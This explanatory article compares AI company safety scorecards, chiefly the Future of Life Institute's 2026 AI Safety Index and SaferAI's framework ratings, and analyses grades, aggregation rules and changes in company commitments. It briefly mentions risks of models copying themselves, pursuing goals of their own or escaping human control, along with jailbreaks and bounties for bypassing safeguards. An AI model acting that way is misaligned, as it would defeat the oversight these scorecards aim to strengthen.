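# Safety scorecards for AI companies, between endorsement and blanket opposition

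## What a safety scorecard is and why its effect is disputed

A safety scorecard for AI companies is a published assessment that grades several companies against the same list of criteria. Typical criteria are whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities before release, whether it has written down what it will do if it finds them, and whether outsiders can check. Non-profits and university researchers make most of these scorecards. They work mainly from public documents, and some also send the companies an optional questionnaire. The scorecards give results as letter grades, percentages or points.

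In the July 2026 edition of one scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the highest grade among nine companies was Anthropic's C+. People who agree that the marks should be this low still disagree about the effect of publishing them. Some think a public grade pushes every company to do better, while others think it mostly makes the top-ranked company look respectable.

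### Frontier developers and what they promise

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI systems at or near the most capable level available at the time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one. Because that level keeps rising, legislators who need a fixed threshold have used computing power. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning. The law places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

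One of those duties is to publish a safety framework, a company's own policy on how it will identify and limit severe risks from its models. Companies wrote these voluntarily at first. Sixteen agreed to do so at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the twelve follow a similar sequence. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with basic technical training to make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model comes close, the company tightens security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and restricts what users can get the model to do.

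The earliest example is the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic (2023) adopted in September of that year. It sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2, then its current model, on level 2, for systems that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be of much use to an attacker. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. The company would release a level 3 model only if expert testers had tried to get it to help with catastrophic misuse and found no such risk.

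A pause pledge is a commitment in a safety framework to stop developing or releasing a model if stated safeguards are missing. Anthropic pledged to "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on a British government proposal, the company called this perhaps the most notable part of its policy and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. Many developers did so in part. Of the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions only for halting a release.

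By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges, the Future of Life Institute reported. Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Graders could therefore reach different verdicts on the same company in the same year, depending on whether they assess written policy or behaviour.

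### Three stances

A charity, union or pension fund may worry about something that all frontier AI developers do, though some do it more carefully than others. It then has to decide how to treat these companies.

The public can use a scorecard to back the most cautious company by buying from it, working for it, and treating its presence at the frontier as good news. That company is then supposed to stay careful while staying competitive, and its rivals are supposed to copy it. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive and so an interested party, sets out the reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and calls the approach a "Race to the Top". His main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest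 in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. He concedes a tension, since the method works better for the company in the lead, but a company that takes the lead speeds up the whole field.

It can oppose all of them, asking the public to refuse their products and jobs and to press for laws that would stop development, and asking the companies to stop, however they compare with one another. This stance makes sense if the best current practice is nowhere near good enough, and one does not have to be a campaigner to believe that. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the recruiting effect is real and usually good. But he considers Anthropic's "top" to be "still woefully inadequate", and says the company draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as well as a race towards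 better practice. If the better practice is still inadequate, he thinks the benefit doesn't justify the faster race to superintelligence. Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because the benefits are large, and because he believes that safe development is possible. Blanket opposition also gives a company no reason to behave better than its rivals, since it treats careful and careless companies alike.

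A safety scorecard grades all the AI companies by the same criteria. The grader asks the public to use the grades when choosing a supplier, an employer or a policy, and asks the companies to disclose enough to be graded and then to meet the criteria. The grader does not have to recommend any company or decide whether anyone should be building these AI systems at all.

A group can grade AI companies while opposing what they do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its worries. When the 2026 grades were released, the institute's chair, MIT professor Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff".

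Applying the same criteria to every company can also put some at a disadvantage because of how they release their models. Mistral, the French developer that came last in 2026, told Axios that the index penalises open-source work. It releases its models' weights, so businesses can modify the models and add their own safety controls. Mistral will score lower on any criterion that rewards developers for keeping control of their models after release, however careful its customers are.

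### Marks and places

On an absolute scale, a company's mark depends only on how far it meets a fixed standard. A relative ranking orders the companies against one another, regardless of how good the best one is. Many scorecards contain both, but readers often notice only one. The table below gives invented marks out of 100 for three companies over two years. The grader has set a pass mark of 70, the score at which it would treat a company's practice as adequate.

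| Company | Mark, year one | Mark, year two | Reaches the pass mark of 70? | Place in both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 41 | No | 1st |
| B | 31 | 35 | No | 2nd |
| C | 12 | 12 | No | 3rd |

Company A ranks first in the first year with a failing score. In the second year its score drops by seven points and it still ranks first, while Company B's score improves but its rank does not change. Someone who sees only the ranking in the last column would conclude that nothing happened, and might also conclude that A is fine. In the second year, B would need 42 points to take first place but 70 to pass.

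Grading companies on an absolute scale does not stop people from ranking them. The Future of Life Institute had its reviewers grade against "absolute performance standards", but its own summary of the findings opened with which companies had stayed on top and which had moved up or down. Hardin's (2025) press release for an earlier edition, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, put both kinds of result in its headline, first the change in rank and then the statement that all companies were falling short. The news agency AFP also combined the two in July 2026. Its summary in Digital Journal, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), named Anthropic as the highest scorer and, in the same sentence, described a global industry that fails to deal with "existential" threats.

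A grader may not state the pass mark, so it needs as much care as the scale. In 2026 the institute described only the three companies with an F as having failing grades. An American reader used to school reports could reasonably take a C+ for a modest pass, yet the panel called the leading companies' efforts against existential risk (the risk of a catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples humanity) "entirely inadequate".

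### Two claims about what grading does

The pressure claim is that public grades push all rated companies to improve. The press reports the grades and tends to name the companies at the bottom. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, an article in Fortune, led with Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. A business choosing an AI supplier can then ask about a poor grade, which is how eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the grades to its readers. A job candidate can go elsewhere, and an employee who already wanted a better policy can cite the grade in a meeting. On this account, the company fixes what the grader marked down to avoid losing customers or staff. Its rivals, including the leader, see the gap close and improve too, so the next edition starts from a higher level. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner, described part of this process when he welcomed the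 first edition in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), saying such assessments can "encourage competitors to adopt more responsible approaches". Tegmark told Axios in 2026 that the institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies, and he took the fact that more than half of them had answered it as a sign that they cared.

The legitimation claim is that a ranking makes the best-scoring company look acceptable even when its absolute mark is poor, because readers remember the rank and forget the mark. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, introduced Anthropic as the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts, in the week those experts had given it a C+. He was criticising the company, which shows how naturally the phrase comes. On this account, a buyer picks the top company and considers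 the safety question settled, a graduate who had doubts about the industry takes a job there, and a legislator treats the firm as the industry's responsible voice. The company gains money, staff and influence, and can cite in its favour a grader that set out to criticise the whole industry. It then has less reason to change as it keeps building at the frontier, and its rivals learn that its level is good enough.

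The claims differ most over the company in first place. If the pressure claim is right, we should expect that company to keep improving after it takes the lead, whereas if the legitimation claim is right, we should expect it to improve more slowly or get worse without consequences. The two claims are easier to reconcile for the companies at the bottom, since a ranking does little to legitimize a firm with an F.

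### The scorecards, and why AI alone is too thin a record

There are four main scorecards of AI companies. The oldest is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other universities began in 2023. It scores what companies disclose about their models, not how good the models are, as Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) explains. AI Lab Watch, one person's unfunded project, followed in April 2024 and was announced in Stein-Perlman's *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024). SaferAI, a French non-profit, released its first ratings of how companies manage risk in October 2024, and its founder told TIME that the purpose was to develop a clear standard (Chow, 2024). The Future of Life Institute's index began in late 2024 and had reached its fourth edition by July 2026. Newer projects include the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which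 the start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It ranks models rather than companies, but iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* quotes its co-founder hoping for the same "race to the top".

The evidence on the effect of scorecards is thin because it comes from four scorecards, none much more than three years old, that grade roughly the same few companies. Over the same period, California passed its law and the European Union introduced its own rules, so a company that published a better safety framework in 2026 may have been responding to legislation, and there is no way to observe what it would have done without the grades. The Future of Life Institute itself linked that year's fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the US and the EU.

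Scorecards have a longer record in other industries. Greenpeace began ranking electronics makers on their environmental policies in 2006, and rating agencies have sold investors sustainability ratings of listed companies for decades, so people can look back at what the rated companies did next. The comparison with AI is limited because a laboratory can take a phone apart to check whether its maker has removed a toxic chemical, while much of what AI graders try to assess is how a company would behave in an emergency that has not happened yet.

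## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a US non-profit that works on reducing large-scale risks from new technology. Its index covers most of what a company does about safety, including how it tests its models, what harm its products have caused, who inside the company could stop a release, and what it tells the public and lawmakers. On 2 December 2026, exactly a year after the release of the previous winter edition, the institute's home page listed the fourth edition, Summer 2026, among its recent projects and no newer edition.

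### How the institute arrived at the 2026 grades

The staff first chose which companies to include. They consulted the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes, as of 11 April 2026, and checked which developers were still investing in frontier systems. They also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. They chose nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which are American or American-owned; Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which are Chinese; and Mistral, which is French and new to the index. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten in April, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in research towards superintelligence.

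The staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. An indicator is one practice or result that they can look up for every company.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release, rewards for finding flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks, watermarking, user privacy, past incidents, military use |
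| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, measures, reduces and governs severe risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people, monitoring of models in internal use, safety research |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published rules for model behaviour, voluntary codes, incident reports, positions on regulation |

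The four indicators on safety frameworks come from SaferAI, which also shared the evidence behind its own ratings.

Most of the evidence is public and dates from no later than 3 June 2026. It includes the technical reports companies release with their models, research papers, policies, benchmark results and press investigations. To fill gaps, the staff emailed every company a 35-question survey on 20 April. Nearly half the questions were about whistleblowing.

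The staff arranged all this in grading sheets, with the companies side by side under each indicator. The sheet on rewards for finding flaws, for example, listed Anthropic's payments of up to $35,000 for a new general method of getting round its safeguards, and OpenAI's offer of $25,000 for the first such method to defeat its protections on five biology questions. xAI pays people who find ordinary security bugs but excludes the behaviour of its models. The staff found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. The sheets also summarised the relevant law in the EU, three American states and China. The institute included the Chinese rules so that reviewers would not judge Chinese companies by the norms of the US, where companies tend to publish voluntary policies.

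Seven reviewers received the sheets and the survey answers on 3 June. Five are academics who work on AI: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng. The other two are Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in each of the domains closest to their own field.

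Reviewers choose that letter by weighing the indicators themselves rather than applying a formula, so one who thinks outside testing matters far more than rewards for finding flaws can grade accordingly. But they share a short scale for each domain. In risk assessment, an A means comprehensive, state-of-the-art tests with strong independent review, a C means partial tests with little outside input and "serious harms mostly controlled", and an F means no credible assessment.

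The institute turns the letters into numbers on the American grade-point scale. An A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, while a plus adds 0.3 and a minus takes off 0.3. It then averages twice:

1. A company's domain score is the average of the grades from all reviewers who marked that domain.
2. Its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

If four reviewers gave a company C, C, C+ and D in one domain, its domain score would be 7.3 / 4, or about 1.83, which would add 0.30 to its overall score. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't distinguish a domain where every reviewer gave a C from one where half gave a B and half a D.

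Because the domains count equally, the ten indicators on information sharing together carry the same weight as the four on existential safety. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each one on existential safety would make up 1/24 of the overall grade and each one on information sharing 1/60. Reviewers can weight them differently, so these fractions are only a rough guide.

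### Weaknesses the institute admits

Companies decide what to disclose, so a low grade can mean that a company does little about safety or that it discloses little of what it does, and the institute concedes that it is hard to tell which. It also can't verify the companies' claims and assumes that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. It left out some important practices, such as how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because companies rarely publish anything about these practices. It warns that focusing on documents may lead it to undervalue safety culture. Reviewers' backgrounds affect their grades, and letting each reviewer choose their own grading weights makes the grades less consistent.

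The institute thinks the index's Current Harms domain probably understates the real harm. Benchmarks measure how a model responds to test questions and miss things like self-harm linked to chatbots, effects on schools and the concentration of power. The institute says readers should treat benchmark results as a minimum estimate of the harm.

The sheets also often describe different models from the same company, a problem the institute doesn't list among its limitations. For xAI, reviewers read about tests for dangerous abilities on Grok 4.1 but benchmark results for Grok 4.3. None of the four benchmark collections had results for Meta's flagship model, Muse Spark, so reviewers had to grade Meta's current harms on the other five indicators. Google's model has a score of 0.00 on a test of social bias, which looks like a technical failure, and its average of 0.87 on that collection is correct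 only without the zero.

### The grades

These are the grades in the Future of Life Institute's main table, with the companies in order of overall score.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
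| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety is the weakest domain, with six Fs. Reviewers wrote that even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy". Those three scored higher because they have done more safety research and given more support to outside researchers, so a D+ in this domain reflects work on the problem more than a plan for solving it. By the institute's count, which builds on a list from AI Lab Watch, Anthropic had published 46 relevant pieces of research since 2023, Google DeepMind 40 and OpenAI 28. Meta had published nine, Alibaba four, and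 the other four companies none.

The three leading companies all received a C+ for risk assessment. Reviewers complained that none of them had run human uplift trials on the models under review. These trials measure whether people with access to a model get further with a dangerous task than people without it. The reviewers also found almost no genuinely independent review of the companies' own tests.

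The institute's text and table don't always match. The table gives OpenAI a C, the grade Axios reported, but the paragraph introducing the results gives it a C+ with the same score of 2.28. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so readers of that paragraph would conclude that its grade hadn't changed. The institute also writes that no company exceeds a C- on existential safety, which is true, but the best grade in the table is a D+, one step lower. It also writes that Anthropic leads five domains and OpenAI leads risk assessment. In the letter grades, OpenAI shares first place on risk assessment with two other companies, and Anthropic shares first place on existential safety with OpenAI, so these leads must come from decimals that the institute did not print.

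### How much depends on the aggregation rule

The institute calculates each company's overall grade by averaging its domain scores and rounding down to the next letter grade. Anthropic's average of 2.66 therefore becomes a C+ (2.3), even though it is much closer to a B- (2.7). xAI's 0.65 becomes an F because a D- starts at 0.7.

Rounding to the nearest letter would give Anthropic a B- and OpenAI a C+, which may be how the C+ got into the text. It would also leave Mistral as the only company with an F, since DeepSeek's 0.47 is closer to 0.7 than to 0. The claims that no company did better than a C+ and that three companies failed both depend on rounding down. The Future of Life Institute's website adds to the confusion by using a scale with only whole letters, on which Anthropic's 2.66, rounded down, is a C.

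Averaging the six printed letter grades gives a different number from the published overall score. Anthropic's letters convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, compared with the published 2.66. The numbers differ because the institute rounds each domain score down before printing it as a letter. This rounding can also change the ranking. Z.ai is 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud on the published scores, but averaging the printed letters would put Alibaba Cloud ahead, 0.68 to 0.57.

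The next table shows what other rules would do to the four highest-scoring companies.

| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published score, rounded down | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |
| Published score, nearest letter | B- | C+ | C | D+ |
| Average of the printed letters, rounded down | C+ (2.55) | C (2.10) | C- (1.95) | D (1.05) |
| The same without existential safety | B- (2.80) | C (2.26) | C (2.14) | D (1.26) |
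| Lowest domain grade | D+ | D+ | D | F |

Whether a company's overall grade should be its average or its lowest domain grade depends on whether good work in one area can make up for bad work in another. With an average, Anthropic's B+ for information sharing partly offsets its D+ for existential safety. That seems reasonable if each domain reduces the overall risk by some amount, but not if existential safety is a condition for everything else, because being open about a system that nobody can control doesn't make it controllable. On that view, the lowest grade is more accurate. But using it would give six of the nine companies an F, and Meta could improve in five domains without changing its overall grade, so it would have less reason to try.

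Anthropic comes first or ties for first under all these rules, which matters for the legitimation claim. It has the best letter grade, alone or tied, in every domain, so no weighting of the printed letters could put another company ahead. The choice of rule does affect whether Anthropic leads alone and its overall grade, which ranges from D+ to B-.

### Grades across four editions

The first edition covered six companies, including Z.ai, which was then called Zhipu AI. The numbers in brackets are the overall scores in the two most recent editions.

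| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D | F | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | D | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
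| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

Up to the winter of 2025, the table fits the pressure claim fairly well. Every company in the first edition except Z.ai had a better grade a year later. Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, however, only Meta's grade rose. The grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud stayed the same. The average score of the eight companies in both editions dropped from 1.56 to 1.39. Anthropic, the company over which the two claims differ most, has had a C+ for three consecutive editions.

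Changes in the index may explain some of the decline, but the two indicators the institute added in 2026 don't seem to have caused it. Both are in the current harms domain, and they cover how companies handle serious incidents and military use, subjects on which reviewers had much to criticise. Yet compared with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), four of the eight companies got a better grade in current harms in 2026 and two got a worse one. The falls were in risk assessment and information sharing, where six of the eight got worse, and in governance, where five did. The institute had not added any indicators to those three domains.

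The panel also changed slightly, with Trager as its one new member. If someone who marks a full letter lower replaces one of a domain's three graders, the domain score drops by 0.33 and the overall score by 0.06. That is twice the 0.03 drop that took OpenAI from a C+ to a C, so we can learn almost nothing from OpenAI's lower grade. The drops at xAI (0.52) and DeepSeek (0.55) are too big to explain this way. Even if the new reviewer had been one of three graders in every domain and had always marked a full letter lower, the overall score would have dropped by only 0.33.

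Another possible cause is the scale itself. In risk assessment, reviewers are supposed to consider how well a company controls serious harms as well as how good its tests are. As models become more capable, the same tests and safeguards control less of the harm the models could do, so a company that changes nothing could go from a B to a C. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+ in this domain, and the institute does not say whether their tests got worse or reviewers expected more of them. Because the grades depend on how dangerous the models are as well as on what companies do, they are harder to use as a record of what companies improved.

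### What the companies did

The institute presented Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth as one of its main findings. Meta had published a fuller safety framework that added loss of control as a type of risk, and had promised to publish a description of how its models should behave. Reviewers noted that it had run more tests of its own and brought in more outside testers. The institute also found that Meta's attitude towards the risks of advanced AI had changed after a leadership reshuffle. It credited Meta with a reward programme that covers catastrophic risks, although according to its own evidence sheet the programme for Meta AI covers only privacy and security problems.

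None of this evidence shows that Meta acted because of the index. The change of leadership and the approaching legal deadlines in the US and the EU could explain its changes just as well. Only the rise in Meta's score, from 1.10 to 1.32, needs an explanation. Its old score would also have put it in fourth place, because xAI and Z.ai, which had ranked between it and Google DeepMind, both dropped below 0.9.

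Mistral disputed the method. It told Axios that the index penalises open-source work, and it told AFP, in a story that eNCA published, that the framework isn't suited to its approach. AFP's report that the three Chinese companies, which also make open models, were in the bottom half of the ranking seems to support Mistral, but AFP had swapped the positions of two of them. Z.ai, which releases the weights of its most capable model, came fifth of nine, and DeepSeek came eighth.

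Mistral has a point about some indicators, such as the one on safeguards that survive when users retrain a model. But open weights can't explain most of its low grade. On AIR-Bench, which tests how often a model refuses requests that regulations or company policies forbid, Z.ai's open model scored highest of the eight with results, at 0.94, while Mistral's scored lowest, at 0.40, and the next lowest was 0.77. Mistral had also signed the Seoul commitments without publishing the safety framework they call for, and the staff found no whistleblower policy. A company can publish both and still release its weights. Mistral promised no changes in its reply.

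The index's own effect is easiest to see in the survey, because companies answer it only for the index. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of the Winter 2025 edition, Cumming (2025) wrote that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time". They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai. Since xAI had answered before, the phrase must mean that fewer than five companies had answered in each of the first two editions. In 2026 five companies answered again, but out of nine instead of eight. Meta answered and, for the first time, xAI did not. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer either. Tegmark told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times".

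In both editions, the five companies that answered the institute's survey also had the five highest scores. Meta moved into the top five when it started answering, and xAI dropped out when it stopped. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer. But answering can also raise a score directly, because taking part is one of the ten indicators on information sharing, and the answers give reviewers evidence on whistleblowing that they might not find elsewhere. Going by the published letter grades, Meta's biggest gain was in information sharing, from D- to D+, which accounted for about 0.1 of its overall rise of 0.22. About three quarters of xAI's fall came from governance and information sharing. DeepSeek's score fell as far as xAI's, though, and it didn't answer in either edition, so the survey can't explain all the changes in scores. The institute hasn't explained why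 xAI stopped answering.

In the survey, companies also disclosed information they had not published. Google DeepMind and Meta shared details of their whistleblowing policies. Z.ai said it had an internal strategy for existential risk but no public one. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents, although this reflects poorly on it.

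## SaferAI's ratings of company safety frameworks

SaferAI's ratings cover much less than the Future of Life Institute's. Since July 2025 SaferAI has graded only each company's safety framework, not its model reports, research papers or incidents. A company earns marks for its written promises and keeps them even if it breaks those promises. In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (the report on tests and safeguards that developers usually publish with a model), although it had committed to sharing its test results. xAI still has the joint highest SaferAI mark, 75%, for promising to tell the public about its risk assessments.

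For its first ratings, in October 2024, SaferAI used everything a company had published. It later narrowed the scope, partly because some companies publish far more than others and partly because a research paper may describe something a company tried only once. In 2022, Anthropic described a way to search for unexpected dangers in its models, but if the method isn't in its current policy, outsiders can't tell whether its staff still use it.

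### From policy text to percentage

SaferAI scores each framework on 65 criteria, which it sorts into four dimensions:

- Risk identification covers which dangers a company tracks, whether it looks for new ones, and whether it has worked out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company would accept and how it would know that it was close to the limit.
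- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards against misuse, and checks that both still work.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object, and who audits the decisions.

SaferAI adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where operators must decide how much risk is acceptable before they can say which precautions are enough. An AI company would first set a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, ideally as a number, such as a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. It would then choose a measurement that shows when a model is becoming dangerous, such as its score on a test of hacking skills, and another that shows whether the safeguards work, such as the share of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) that succeed. Finally, it would give reasons to believe that safeguards of that strength keep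 a model of that ability within the tolerance.

No company has done all of this. None states its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, and none scores above 10% for setting a measurable standard for the safeguards on its released models. SaferAI calls its criteria aspirational because they describe practices that other industries took decades to develop.

On each criterion a framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. It scores 0% if the company doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 50% if it addresses it with important gaps, and 100% if nothing is missing. A firm promise such as "we will" scores higher than a conditional one such as "we may consider". SaferAI averages the criteria within each dimension, weighted by how important it thinks they are, and the four dimensions count equally towards the total. One researcher scored the first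 three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked that the marks were consistent across companies. SaferAI published the quotation and reasoning behind each mark, over 100,000 words in all, so outsiders can dispute individual marks, which isn't possible with the Future of Life Institute's confidential grades.

Under its risk tolerance criterion, for example, SaferAI looks for a clear statement of the highest level of each type of risk that the company would accept. A description in words or a scenario is enough.

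Meta lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent under each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, and SaferAI gave it 75%. xAI got 50%. It has a figure for misuse, "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" from certain kinds of attack, but none for a loss of control over its models. Google DeepMind got 10%. It refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm", and it explicitly sets no limit for the risk that a model pursues goals of its own.

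Meta's 75% is averaged with much lower marks. On the next criterion, which asks for a tolerance that combines probability and severity, it got 10% for saying it hopes to quantify risks in future. It got 0% on justifying its choice of limits. Its combined mark for risk tolerance is 22%, the highest of any company. Including the other criteria, Meta got 27% for risk analysis and evaluation, which counts for a quarter of its overall score of 21%.

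### Why the scores moved

In October 2024 SaferAI scored companies from 0 to 5. Anthropic scored highest, at 2.2, and xAI got 0. In July 2025 SaferAI switched to percentages and the 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI rated no company's risk management better than "weak".

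Anthropic's score appears to have dropped by nine points from 44% (2.2 out of 5), but the new method could explain most or all of the drop. It no longer counted research and model reports, as the 2024 method had. That probably hurt Google DeepMind too, since SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said it had done good safety research but made few solid commitments. Anthropic had also changed its policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists version 2.0 in October 2024 and two more versions in the spring of 2025. Without a score for the old policy under the new method, we can't separate the two causes. xAI's rise is easier to explain, because it published a draft framework in February 2025.

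In December 2025 SaferAI released scores for the twelve companies that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers. SaferAI used the same criteria as in July, so the two sets of scores are comparable.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
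| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
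| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

Of the five companies in the July ratings, only xAI and Google DeepMind had revised their frameworks in the meantime, and both had weakened some of their commitments.

xAI had promised in February 2025 to have outsiders attack its safeguards to find flaws. In the August version it wrote only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, and that became "may notify". The changes lowered its marks on five criteria. SaferAI also noted that xAI's draft had set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, that the final version had none, and that Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability.

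Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0 in September 2025. Version 2.0 defined one danger threshold as a model that speeds up AI research to, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, where version 3.0 refers to "historical rates". The company also replaced the three internal councils it had named to review safety decisions with an "appropriate governance function". Version 3.0 also allows it to justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose.

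These changes barely show in the totals. Google DeepMind stayed at 20%, perhaps because it had also added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. xAI dropped from 18% to 16%. Anthropic and Meta each dropped by a point without changing anything, presumably because SaferAI rechecked all the companies' marks for consistency whenever one company revised its framework. A one-point change can therefore come from regrading alone, and xAI's drop was only slightly larger. With 65 criteria, a criterion of average weight makes up about 1.5% of the total. If a company lost 25 percentage points on each of five such criteria, its total would drop by only 1.9 points. Marks on single criteria therefore show much more clearly than the overall score whether a company has weakened its policy.

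A revision that lowers the score may still be an improvement if the company has learned that an earlier commitment didn't make sense. SaferAI says it can't tell learning from backsliding when a company gives no reasons. It contrasts the two revisions with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in which Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause pledge but explained why at length. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* dates that version to 24 February 2026, so it came too late to be included in these scores.

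### The peer ceiling

SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. This score, which SaferAI calls the peer ceiling, is 54%, three times the median of 18%.

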